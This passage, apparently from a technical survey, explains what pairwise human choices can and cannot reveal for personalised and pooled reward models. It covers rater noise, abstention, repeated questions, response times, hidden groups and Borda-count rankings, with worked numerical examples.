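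| | Everyone favours A | Half favour A, half favour B |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 80% | 50% |
| Agreement, same person asked twice | 68% | 68% |
| Agreement, two different people | 68% | 50% |
| Persistent disagreement, τ | 0 | 0.36 |

Each person in either population repeats their answer 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. When everyone favours A, two different people also agree 68% of the time. When the population is divided, two randomly chosen people share a favourite half of the time, and then agree 68% of the time. Otherwise they have opposite favourites and agree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so their average agreement is 50%. Disagreement in the divided population is therefore 50% between people and 32% within them, and twice the gap is 0.36.

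If everyone favours A, a pooled model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time, and knowing who is choosing can't improve on that. In the divided population, a pooled model is right half the time, while a model given each person's favourite would be right 80%.

The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also found 68% agreement. Its participants judged answers to their own past questions, so the study has no figure for how often different people agree on the same pair, and the 68% could reflect either situation. Many people judged the same prompts in Community Alignment, so it could provide that figure. Asking the same raters to judge some of those prompts again would show how often they agree with themselves.

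A developer who knows that τ is 0.36 still doesn't know who favours what. In the divided population, a person who chooses A once has an 80% chance of favouring A, and a second A raises this to 94%. But when asked twice, 32% of people will give one answer of each kind, and the developer then learns nothing about which option they favour.

### Evidence from other questions and from groups

The proof that forced choices can't identify τ assumes that nobody knows which answers came from the same person. PRISM and Community Alignment record which answers to different prompts came from the same rater, and this can partly substitute for repeats. If people who choose a secular condolence also tend to choose a secular wedding reading, and only a shared trait connects the two answers, then some of the disagreement must be lasting. Finding no such pattern would prove little, because a person's taste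 in condolences might not extend to weddings.

Knowing which groups raters belong to can also help. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that uses information about raters' backgrounds to reduce noise while keeping systematic disagreement, without collecting new answers. Suppose that half the raters are secular and half religious, and that 80% of the secular group and 40% of the religious group choose the secular message. The groups' average leans are 0.6 and −0.2, which have a variance of 0.16, so τ must be at least 0.16. Differences within each group would add to τ, but the group averages can't separate them from noise. Finding unlabelled groups is harder, and Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that two-way choices are not enough to do it.

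### What an abstain option adds

Repeated forced choices do not establish what share of people have no preference. The divided population, in which everyone chooses their favourite 80% of the time, has the same retest rate and the same agreement between people as a population in which 18% always prefer A, 18% always prefer B and 64% never have a preference. A developer might personalise for everyone in the first population, but personalisation would benefit only about a third of people in the second, and a model fitted to the rest would be learning from random choices.

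Asking each person a third time wouldn't separate these populations either. Asking a fourth time would, but only slightly, since 41% of people in one population and 44% in the other would give the same answer all four times.

An abstain option distinguishes the two populations immediately, since nobody would use it in one and 64% would in the other. In general, the share of people who abstain equals α, and the share who choose A minus the share who choose B equals μ. Abstentions alone don't identify τ, because the people who choose could be waverers or members of settled camps. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeats and abstentions together identify all three quantities.

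This assumes that offering the option to abstain doesn't change what people think, or how strong a preference they need before they express it. In practice, a rater with a slight preference may abstain to avoid a difficult decision. A developer could check the assumptions by randomly assigning raters to two groups, and letting only one group abstain. If the assumptions hold, the share choosing A in the forced-choice group should equal the share choosing A in the other group plus half the share who abstain.

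A single abstain button also combines different reactions. Someone who finds both messages equally good needs no further help, but someone who can't compare them because they don't understand the situation may need more information. Saravanan and colleagues show that a single button reveals only the combined share of these reactions, and that separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would reveal each share. If people can abstain both times a repeated question is asked, the data also show whether some people consistently abstain more than others, and whether those people tend to lean in a particular direction.

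### How many answers it takes

Once a quantity is identifiable, more data makes its estimate more precise. In either population with 68% retest agreement, 100 people answering twice would give an estimate of τ with a standard error of about 0.09, small enough to distinguish 0.36 from 0, provided that μ is already known fairly precisely. With ten people, the standard error would be about 0.3.

Having few raters also biases the estimate of τ downward. The usual calculation subtracts the square of an estimated average, and squaring a noisy estimate tends to give too large a result. The bias is (1 − μ²) divided by the number of single answers, which is 0.1 for an evenly divided pair with ten answers. Saravanan and colleagues give a correction that removes this bias.

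They tested their method on simulated raters, using 120 questions of each of three kinds. The first kind had little persistent disagreement and few people without a preference, so the right action was to average the noise away. The second had high persistent disagreement (τ = 0.35), so the right action was to personalise. On the third, many people had no preference (α = 0.35), so the right action was to ask for more feedback or abstain. All three kinds had the same set of μ values, so forced choices couldn't distinguish them. Each question received 512 forced choices, plus between 2 and 64 repeated pairs and the same number of answers with an abstain option.

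The method needed both repeats and abstentions to reliably recover all three kinds of question. With only repeats, it identified the questions that called for personalising but couldn't tell the other two kinds apart. With only abstentions, it identified the questions on which many people had no preference but couldn't distinguish noise from persistent disagreement.

The simulation used no human answers and trained no reward model. Its raters followed the model's assumptions exactly, so the simulation confirms that the calculations work but not that real people behave as the model assumes. There are good reasons to doubt each of the main assumptions.

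### If people remember their first answer

The covariance measures persistent disagreement only if people give their second answer without relying on their first. If they remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, its noise carries over to the second and looks like a lasting preference.

Suppose everyone chooses A with a probability of 0.8, but one person in ten repeats a remembered answer when asked again. Retest agreement rises from 68% to about 71%, while agreement between different people stays at 68%. The estimate of τ becomes 0.064, even though everyone has the same preferences. This error would encourage a developer to personalise a model when there are no individual differences to learn.

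In *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020) asked participants to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes and 127 questions earlier. About 60% succeeded, and the researchers attributed 17% of these successes to memory. The other successful participants had presumably kept the same opinion or guessed correctly. The researchers also tried to disrupt some participants' memory by having them spend a minute judging whether sentences were grammatical, but this made no difference.

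The effect is much smaller after four months. In *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) asked similar questions of 3,809 members of a German survey panel, who had answered on an 11-point scale. People said they remembered their answer in 31% of cases, and they were exactly right in 34% of those. When they said they didn't remember, they still reproduced their answer 27% of the time. If memory explains the difference of seven percentage points, it accounts for only about 2% of all answers.

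Both studies asked people to recall an answer, so they show how much memory could affect a retest, not how much it would. Neither tested choices between model responses, which may be easier or harder to remember than a number on a scale. Rettig and Struminskaya also found that people were more likely to remember extreme answers to questions about beliefs and attitudes. If the same is true of choices between model responses, memory would mostly affect the choices people felt strongly about, which were less noisy already.

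### If people change between answers

Waiting longer reduces the memory problem but gives people's preferences time to change. If 10% of people in the divided population switch their favourite between sessions, the covariance falls from 0.36 to about 0.29, even though everyone had a real preference both times. Seror (2026) raises a similar concern in the economics paper *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, which groups households by their grocery purchases and assumes that each household's preferences stay fixed. Seror notes that changing preferences could make the differences between households look smaller.

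If the interval is too short, a temporary preference can look like a lasting one. A grieving person may want comfort at two o'clock and again at three, and a retest after an hour would count this preference as persistent. Whether a preference counts as lasting therefore depends on the interval. A developer who plans to use a person's choices for a year should repeat the questions after months, while an hour may be long enough if the choices will be discarded when the conversation ends.

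Schwarz and colleagues cite one experiment with health questionnaires that found no significant difference in consistency between answers repeated after two days and after two weeks. The result might not transfer to preferences between two chatbot responses, which may be less stable than views about health.

A third session can help distinguish change from noise. Noise lowers agreement by the same amount whatever the interval between sessions, whereas real change lowers it more as the interval grows. Agreement also declines as people forget their earlier answers, so the clearest evidence would come from sessions that are all several months apart.

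### If indifferent people don't guess evenly

The model assumes that people with no preference pick each response half the time. Real raters may instead favour the response on the left, the longer one or the one they read last. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge this and show that, if people with no preference don't choose evenly, forced choices no longer identify even the average direction of preference.

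Suppose 60% of raters choose A. Those raters could have no preference and pick A because it is on the left, while the other 40% prefer B. The majority would then have chosen A even though everyone with a preference prefers B.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), an experiment on ratings of text and audio, reports a recency bias, in which people favour the option they encounter last. Varying the order of the responses can correct for this bias in the overall share, but it increases disagreement between individuals, because two people with the same bias can choose different responses when they see them in opposite orders.

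A retest should show the two responses in a random order each time, chosen independently of the previous order, so that a habit of picking one side counts as noise. Suppose everyone is indifferent, but half always pick the left-hand response and half always pick the right-hand one. If A is on the left both times, the data will look exactly like two groups with lasting, opposite preferences, with a τ of 1. If the researcher always swaps the responses the second time, everyone will reverse their answer and the covariance will be as low as −1, which could hide real disagreement among other raters.

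### When persistent disagreement is worth serving

Even a perfect estimate of τ doesn't show why people differ. Saravanan and colleagues say that τ could reflect different values, different interpretations of the task or different standards for judging responses. A rater who still believes that Jacob Zuma is South Africa's president will choose the answer that names him every time. In the data, this mistake looks the same as a stable taste for secular condolences, and a model personalised on it would learn to misinform that person.

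The decision rule in their simulation also involves choices that can't be settled by statistics. It recommends personalising only when τ is above 0.15 and α is no higher than 0.15. If 20% of people have no preference on a question and the rest are split evenly between two settled camps, the rule recommends asking for more feedback, even though personalising would help 80% of people and leave the others no worse off. Saravanan and colleagues justify giving priority to α as the cautious option. That makes sense if a high α suggests that people didn't understand the question, but less sense if they liked both responses.

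Even when τ is zero, one response may not suit everyone. Kops and colleagues point out that the hidden types in a model of choice can be different people or different states of one person. If everyone wants comfort on bad days and blunt advice on good ones, people will not differ in any lasting way, and the method will classify all the variation as noise. A per-user term would not help here, but a model could still do better by asking what kind of day the user is having.

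## What choices reveal about strength of preference and hidden groups

Asking someone the same question repeatedly can show whether a preference lasts, but not how strong it is. Even after a thousand repetitions, someone with strong tastes and noisy choices would look the same as someone with weak tastes and careful choices. When the data contain only one answer per person, choices between two responses can also hide groups with opposite tastes.

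### Strong tastes or careful choices

The usual Bradley–Terry formula leaves out the noise scale, s, which measures how much the value a person places on a response varies between occasions. With s included, the formula is:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((r(A) − r(B)) / s))

A larger s moves the probability towards 50%. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let s vary between prompts and note that choices identify only the reward gap divided by s. If both double, nothing observable changes:

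| | Reward gap | Noise scale | Chooses A | Same answer when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless rater with strong tastes | 2 | 2 | 73% | 61% |
| Careful rater with weak tastes | 1 | 1 | 73% | 61% |

Asking about other responses doesn't help either if the careless rater's gaps and noise are always twice the other rater's. The ordinary formula sets s to 1 for everyone, so it gives both raters a gap of 1.

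This is often harmless when a model serves one person. Dividing all of someone's rewards by the same number doesn't change their ranking of responses or the ratios between gaps in reward. Those ratios are enough even for decisions under risk. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes one such decision, between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre.

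The ambiguity matters more when a developer compares people. Adding up fitted rewards across raters gives careful raters more influence than careless ones who feel just as strongly. If the RLHF penalty is the same for everyone, a careful rater would also get a more heavily personalised model than a careless one with identical tastes.

Economists who study consumer choice have the same problem. Hess and Rose explain in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that choices identify only the product of a person's tastes and a scale factor, which is larger when the person's choices are less noisy. One approach is to explain differences in scale using measured variables, such as characteristics of the respondent or the choice. Hess and Rose trace this approach to work including a 1993 paper by Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere.

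Other economists tried to separate scale from taste using the choices alone. They reasoned that a careful person should appear more sensitive to every attribute at once. But people who care a lot about one attribute may also care a lot about the others, which produces the same pattern.

Hess and Rose demonstrate this with a Danish experiment in which 2,197 people chose between routes that differed in travel time and cost. In a model with normally distributed tastes, adding a scale factor for each person, meant to capture how noisily they choose, improved the log-likelihood (a measure of fit) by about 307 points. A model with lognormal tastes fitted better still without a scale factor, and adding one gained only 3 points. The scale factor had apparently improved the first model mainly by letting it fit a skewed distribution of tastes, rather than by capturing differences in noise.

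The same could happen with a reward model that estimates how careful each rater is. Attention tests would provide some outside evidence of care, but raters may fail them because the topic doesn't interest them, so the tests may partly measure taste.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Noise is only one way that choices can differ from preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allow for every possible way. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

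Someone who always chooses the secular condolence message may prefer it, may prefer the religious one and always choose what they like less, or may have no preference and choose out of habit. The Bradley–Terry formula allows the second explanation, because a reward gap of −1 with a noise scale of −1 gives the same 73% chance of choosing the secular message as a gap of 1 with a scale of 1. Developers exclude this explanation by requiring the scale to be positive, which is an assumption about people that they did not learn from the choices.

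Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out perverse ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. They also argue that a planner that just reproduces the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero, is simpler than any realistic account of human wants and biases. They call this last claim a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments.

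Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Some assumptions are still more plausible than others, and nobody seriously thinks that raters usually choose the response they like less. They also point out that people judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree.

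For personalisation, this means that collecting more choices can't test the assumption used to infer preferences from them. Asking people how strongly they feel doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted. But it may let a developer replace a doubtful assumption, such as equal noise for everyone, with a more plausible one.

### Two anchor questions

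Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add questions about single responses. In their model, the value of each response follows a normal distribution, and both its mean and its standard deviation can differ between responses. The probability of choosing A over B is then:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (mean of A − mean of B) / √(SD of A² + SD of B²) )

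Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, people choose A 76% of the time. Doubling all four numbers also gives 76%, and so does adding 10 to both means. Comparisons therefore don't uniquely determine the means and standard deviations.

Fang and colleagues prove that two anchors do. An anchor is a fixed threshold, and the label records whether a response's value reaches it. Suppose people say whether a response is at least acceptable, which defines a value of 0, and whether it is excellent, which defines a value of 1:

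| | At least acceptable | Excellent | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 84% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Response B | 69% | 50% | 1 | 2 |

Half the answers call each response excellent, so both means lie at the "excellent" threshold. In a normal distribution, 84% of values lie above a point one standard deviation below the mean, and 69% lie above a point half a standard deviation below it. The "acceptable" threshold is therefore one standard deviation below A's mean and half a standard deviation below B's. Since the thresholds are 1 apart, A's standard deviation is 1 and B's is 2. In a direct comparison, people would choose each response half the time, so their choices would not reveal this difference.

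The method assumes that "acceptable" and "excellent" mean the same thing every time they are used. If one rater is stricter than another, the anchors give each person's mean and standard deviation in that person's own units, which again makes people hard to compare. If the labels come from many raters, the standard deviation combines lasting differences between them with each rater's noise.

Fang and colleagues have not yet tested anchors answered by human raters. They generated the labels from the scores of existing reward models and AI judges, and set the thresholds at percentiles of those scores. For a small Llama model trained on one preference dataset, anchors based on a reward model called Skywork raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 73.2% to 82.1%. Some of this gain may come from copying Skywork's quality judgements rather than identifying the standard deviation. On another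 benchmark, the version anchored by one of the AI judges scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

### Response times and graded answers

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the time a choice takes might reveal its strength. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model from psychology. It describes a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero and drifts towards the better response, with random fluctuations. The person chooses when the total reaches a barrier at +a or −a. The drift, r, is the reward gap, and a higher barrier means a more cautious person. The model gives these formulas:

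P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−2ar)

average decision time = a · tanh(ar) / r

The probability of choosing A depends only on the barrier a times the gap r. A hasty person with a gap of 1 and a barrier of 0.5 therefore chooses A 73% of the time, as does a cautious person with a gap of 0.5 and a barrier of 1. But the cautious person takes four times as long on average, so their response times distinguish them.

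Decision times are particularly informative about strong preferences. With a barrier of 1, doubling the gap from 2 to 4 halves the average decision time but raises the choice rate only from 98% to almost 100%, a difference that takes many choices to detect.

The drift-diffusion model also has a noise scale, the size of the random fluctuations, which Sawarni and colleagues fix at 1. Multiplying the drift, the barrier and the fluctuations by the same number changes neither choices nor response times, so response times can separate caution from strength of preference only if we assume that everyone's evidence fluctuates equally.

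*Time will tell* (2018), an economics paper, makes weaker assumptions. It gives a condition on the distribution of response times under which choices reveal which option a person prefers, whatever form the noise takes. The condition concerns the direction of a preference more than its strength. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers models that infer the reward of a new type of rater from examples in their input. It proves that choices alone are not always enough, and that adding response times solves the problem if those times follow the drift-diffusion model. But its method assumes several raters with exactly the same reward, which doesn't suit a model meant for one person.

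When people choose between chatbot responses, they spend much of the recorded time reading. Sawarni and colleagues assume that the time spent on anything other than deciding is known, but acknowledge that in language tasks it may depend on the text. They also assume that all users share one reward function, and they ran their tests on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, including an image task.

Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of each rater's response times. They rank the rater's choices from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to put larger gaps between the chosen and rejected options when the choice was faster. Ranking within each rater keeps slow readers from looking indifferent, but it means the times can't be used to tell which of two raters feels more strongly. With simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry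 model. In their language-model test, they measured strength of preference by agreement between raters instead of response time.

Graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better", are another possibility. Khorasani and colleagues convert the grades into margins, which the reward gap should exceed, and ask when known margins identify the noise scale for a prompt. Grades that fit together perfectly don't identify it, although they look the most trustworthy. Suppose the margin is 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 2 for a over c. Giving the responses values of 2, 1 and 0 reproduces all three margins, so a change in the rewards can compensate for any change in the scale. If the margin for a over c were 3, no such values would exist and the scale would be identifiable.

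A single comparison isn't enough to identify the scale either, and most prompts in the data used by Khorasani and colleagues have only one pair of responses. Their proof also treats as known some quantities that developers can't observe directly. In practice, the researchers estimate the scale by pooling data across prompts, and they warn that the estimate may reflect errors in their models as well as noise in people's judgements.

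### Hidden groups

Developers often don't know which groups their raters belong to, or even which groups exist, and two-way choices from different people may not reveal them. For example, everyone in two populations might have completely stable preferences among three responses, a, b and c. In one population, half the people rank them a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. In the other, all six rankings are equally common.

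| | Two opposite groups | Six equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Any two responses | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Favourite of the three | a 50%, b 0%, c 50% | 33% each |
| Among people who choose a over b, share who choose b over c | 100% | 33% |

If each person judges only one pair, the two populations produce identical data, so a developer can't tell whether b is nobody's favourite or the favourite of a third of the population.

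Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data limit it to a range but don't fix its value. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends first working out that range from the data alone, then showing how each added assumption narrows it. Here, the share of people who rank the responses in the order a, b, c could be anything from 0 to 50%.

Full rankings would distinguish the populations, and so would two comparisons by the same person, as the last row shows. Asking each person for a single favourite is also enough. People who choose b over c either like b best or rank the responses a, b, c. The share who rank them a, b, c is therefore the share who choose b over c minus the share whose favourite is b. That share is 50% with two opposite groups and about 17% with six equal ones.

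### What three-way choices can identify

Chidambaram and colleagues study the same problem with noisy choices. In their model, each response has a list of features, such as how informative it is, and each person has a weight for every feature. A response's reward is its features multiplied by the person's weights and added up. The probability of choosing a response is proportional to e^reward, which for two responses is the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise scale of 1. The paper asks when choices identify how the weights are distributed across the population:

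- One choice between two responses per person is not enough, however many people answer. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, every pair splits 50/50, whatever the weights are.
- One choice among three or more responses per person is enough, under certain conditions. This theorem comes from a 2012 economics paper by Jeremy Fox and colleagues.
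- Many choices between two responses by one person identify that person's weights, if the pairs differ in enough ways. The number of pairs needed grows with the number of features.

Suppose a feature has a value of 1 for response a, 0 for b and −1 for c. If half the population gives it a weight of 2 and the other half −2, about 12% of people will choose b from the three. If everyone gives it a weight of 0, 33% will.

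The paper's title refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences", but the third result shows that three-way choices aren't always necessary. The abstract also says that two-way comparisons are insufficient whenever each user provides a finite amount of data, while the proof covers only one comparison per user. Two comparisons per user are enough to distinguish the two populations in its counterexample. In the population with weights of 2 and −2, about 40% of people would choose a over b and then b over c, compared with 25% if everyone had a weight of 0.

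The theorem about three-way choices has demanding conditions. Extreme weights must be rare enough, the responses must vary freely in every feature, and what people see must be unrelated to their weights. The last condition is doubtful in PRISM, because participants wrote their own prompts. Community Alignment comes closer to meeting the conditions, because researchers wrote the prompts and each prompt has four responses.

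The theorem also assumes that the form of the noise is known. Without that assumption, we can't distinguish groups with settled preferences from people who waver using one answer per person, even if each person chooses among three responses.

Even when three-way choices identify the groups, learning them can be hard. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and gave each user one choice. Their method sorts users into groups and trains a language model for each group. For the two opposite groups, its accuracy was 51.5% and 55.0% with two-way choices, and 58.4% for both with three-way choices. Models trained knowing each user's true group reached 76.0% and 77.3%.

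*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses "ternary preferences" in a different sense, where the third possibility is a tie between two responses. Recording ties helps to measure indifference, but each comparison still has only two responses.

### Why the axes of a personal reward model have no names

A reward model may represent each response by thousands of numbers, and one person's choices are far too few to estimate a separate weight for each. Low-rank models therefore describe users with a few shared axes and give each user one weight per axis. The choices don't determine which axes to use, so they don't justify naming an axis "warmth", for example, and saying that a user scores high on it.

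Suppose a model has two axes, warmth and detail, and a user's reward is 2 × warmth + 1 × detail. The same reward is also 1.5 × (warmth + detail) + 0.5 × (warmth − detail). A model could use this sum and difference as its axes, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and predict exactly the same choices. Another user's weights of 1 and −1 on the original axes would become 0 and 1 on the new ones, so this user appears to care about two things in the first description and only one in the second.

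Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. A user's reward is e · V · w, where e is the list of numbers that represents the response, the columns of V are the shared axes and w contains the user's weights. For any invertible matrix R, replacing V with VR and w with R⁻¹w leaves the reward unchanged, because R and R⁻¹ cancel. A penalty on large weights could favour some axes over others, but Eldagla and colleagues apply their penalty to the product Vw, which the replacement also leaves unchanged.

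This product, the user's overall reward direction, doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so researchers can compare two users' directions, or describe a population's average direction, without naming any axis. The length of a user's direction is harder to interpret because it also depends on the noise scale. A long direction may mean that the user has strong tastes or that they choose carefully.

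LoRe, an earlier low-rank method, requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. This rules out most changes of axes, but not necessarily all. With three axes, for example, every user's direction lies inside a triangle whose corners are the axes, and a slightly larger triangle would contain the same users, so its corners could serve as the axes instead. The restriction also prevents LoRe from representing two users with opposite tastes when there is only one axis, whereas the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose can give them weights of opposite sign.

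To name an axis, researchers need evidence other than the choices. They could ask raters which responses are warmer, or use the PRISM survey, in which participants said how much various qualities mattered to them. Eldagla and colleagues tried to interpret their population's average direction, which doesn't depend on the axes, by comparing it with directions for eleven named concepts. They derived these from contrasting texts written by a language model. Changing which model wrote the texts shifted the concept directions by more than the similarities they wanted to measure.

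## What a pooled model learns from people who disagree

Most developers train a pooled model without looking for hidden groups among their raters. When raters disagree, the model ranks responses by how often they beat the alternatives that raters happened to see, not by the raters' average reward. A response that few people want can therefore rank first.

### Why a mixture of raters doesn't fit the formula

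Suppose half the raters care a great deal about three responses, a, b and c, and give them rewards of 6, 3 and 0. The other half are indifferent and pick at random. Every rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but the pooled choices don't:

| | Raters who care | Indifferent raters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a over b | 95% | 50% | 73% |
| Choose b over c | 95% | 50% | 73% |
| Choose a over c | 99.8% | 50% | 75% |

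In a Bradley–Terry model, the gaps between rewards add up. If 73% choose a over b and 73% choose b over c, each gap is about 0.98. The gap between a and c should be about 1.95, so 88% should choose a over c. Only 75% do, which is the maximum because the indifferent half always splits evenly.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model can't, in general, represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry raters. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an exact test. Each share implies a reward gap, and a Bradley–Terry model fits only if the gaps add up to zero around every loop, from a to b, b to c and c back to a. Here they add up to about 0.9, although every rater prefers the same order.

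### Ranking by Borda count

Training still finds the reward model that best fits the pooled choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this model ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative when a randomly drawn rater judges. The name comes from an equivalent rule for ranking candidates in elections.

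Training adjusts each response's reward until its predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual win rate. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, the response that wins more often ends up with the higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give any response any reward. Shirali and colleagues show that the rewards implied by DPO rank responses in the same order.

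If all raters share one reward function, the Borda count gives the same ranking as that function. If they don't, its ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward, the usual standard of comparison in this research. Shirali and colleagues give a reason for that standard. Choices don't identify the absolute level of anyone's rewards, and only a weighted average of rewards gives the same ranking whatever those levels are. Maximising the reward of the worst-off group, for example, would require knowing the levels.

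In one of their examples, three equally common types of rater judge summaries of different lengths:

| | Wants long | Wants short | Mildly prefers medium | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium summary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long summary | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Between a medium and a short summary, raters who want long summaries and raters who mildly prefer medium both choose medium 73% of the time, while raters who want short summaries choose it only 5% of the time. Overall, medium wins 50.3% of these comparisons, and by symmetry it also wins 50.3% against long. Short and long split evenly. The pooled model therefore ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average reward. The raters who want short summaries feel three times as strongly as those who mildly prefer medium, but they can express this only by choosing short 95% of the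 time.

The margin is so small that a real dataset could easily fail to show it. The same effect can be much larger when a majority has a mild preference and a minority has a strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly students from high-income families. These students slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which greatly harms the few students who need it.

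Siththaranjan and colleagues also found a safety problem in the HH data, which mix judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to draw a harmful response from a chatbot. A model trained only on harmlessness judgements scored the harmful response above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts, and a model trained only on helpfulness judgements did so for 52.4%. A model trained on both, with no record of which standard each rater was applying, did so for 25.1%.

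Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores instead of one. The range is wide where the training judgements conflict, so a cautious developer can use the lower end as the score. One version of this reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### How the choice of alternatives changes the ranking

The medium summary beats both of its rivals, so it comes first however often each length appears in the data. Other rankings depend on what the developer shows to raters. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common groups:

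| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response b | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response c | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response b wins 50.2% of its comparisons with a, but a beats c 57.5% of the time, compared with 52.0% for b. If c makes up 2% of the sampled responses, with a and b equally common, b ranks first because of its lead over a. If c makes up 4%, a's better record against c is enough to put a first. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data wouldn't remove the difference in ranking.

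To see how often this could happen, Shirali and colleagues estimated how three political groups valued the possible answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions. For 20% of the questions, changing how often each answer appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking. In half of these cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough. The other 80% of rankings were stable, though dividing people into more groups might have revealed more disagreement.

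Raters usually compare responses that developers have sampled from a language model, so the kinds of responses that model tends to produce affect what the pooled reward model learns. Zhang and colleagues sampled more varied responses for Community Alignment, which changes what each response is compared with. This could change the pooled ranking even if the raters' tastes were the same as in other datasets.

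### Why anonymous choices don't reveal the average reward

A better way of fitting the pooled choices can't solve the problem in general, because populations with different average rewards can make identical choices:

| | Mixed population | Uniform population |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 70% prefer A by 1, 30% prefer B by 3 | Everyone prefers A by about 0.1 |
| Share choosing A | 53% | 53% |
| Average gap | 0.2 in favour of B | 0.1 in favour of A |

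This ambiguity arises because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. Someone who prefers B by 3 chooses it 95% of the time. Someone who prefers it by 30 chooses it nearly 100% of the time, but affects the average reward difference ten times as much. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward without information about who made which choice.

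Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this could reduce average reward in the worst case. Their rewards run from 0 to 1, and β sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. Even when β is 10, so that people almost never choose a worthless response over a perfect one, any method given one comparison per person can end up with only a fifth of the best achievable average reward. For large β, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad, and worse still when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, trains a model to win at least half of its comparisons with any rival model. It has the best possible worst-case guarantee, but we can infer little from that about typical cases.

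A second judgement from the same rater shows how widely people differ. As in the calculation of persistent disagreement, the average product of two answers reveals how much choice probabilities vary between people. Shirali and colleagues use this to estimate the variance of the reward gap and add a correction to DPO:

share choosing A ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ · σ″(average gap) · variance of the gap

Here σ is the logistic function and σ″ is its second derivative. Standard DPO omits the second term. The two judgements can concern different prompts, because the method trains a model to predict pairs of judgements by one person and then applies it to the same question asked twice.

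The correction is approximate. In the mixed population above, the average gap is −0.2 and the variance is 3.36, so the formula predicts that 49% will choose A, but 53% do. The variance measures how spread out people's preferences are, but it doesn't capture that the minority feels much more strongly than the majority.

Finding that out takes more repeats. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, start from an exact formula for a person's reward gap, where p is their probability of choosing A:

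gap = [p − (1−p)] + [p² − (1−p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1−p)³]/3 + …

With each extra answer from the same person, we can estimate one more term. The second term always equals half the first, so a second answer to the same question can't change which response ranks higher. In the mixed population, A still ranks higher when the first seven terms are added up, and B correctly ranks higher once the eighth is included.

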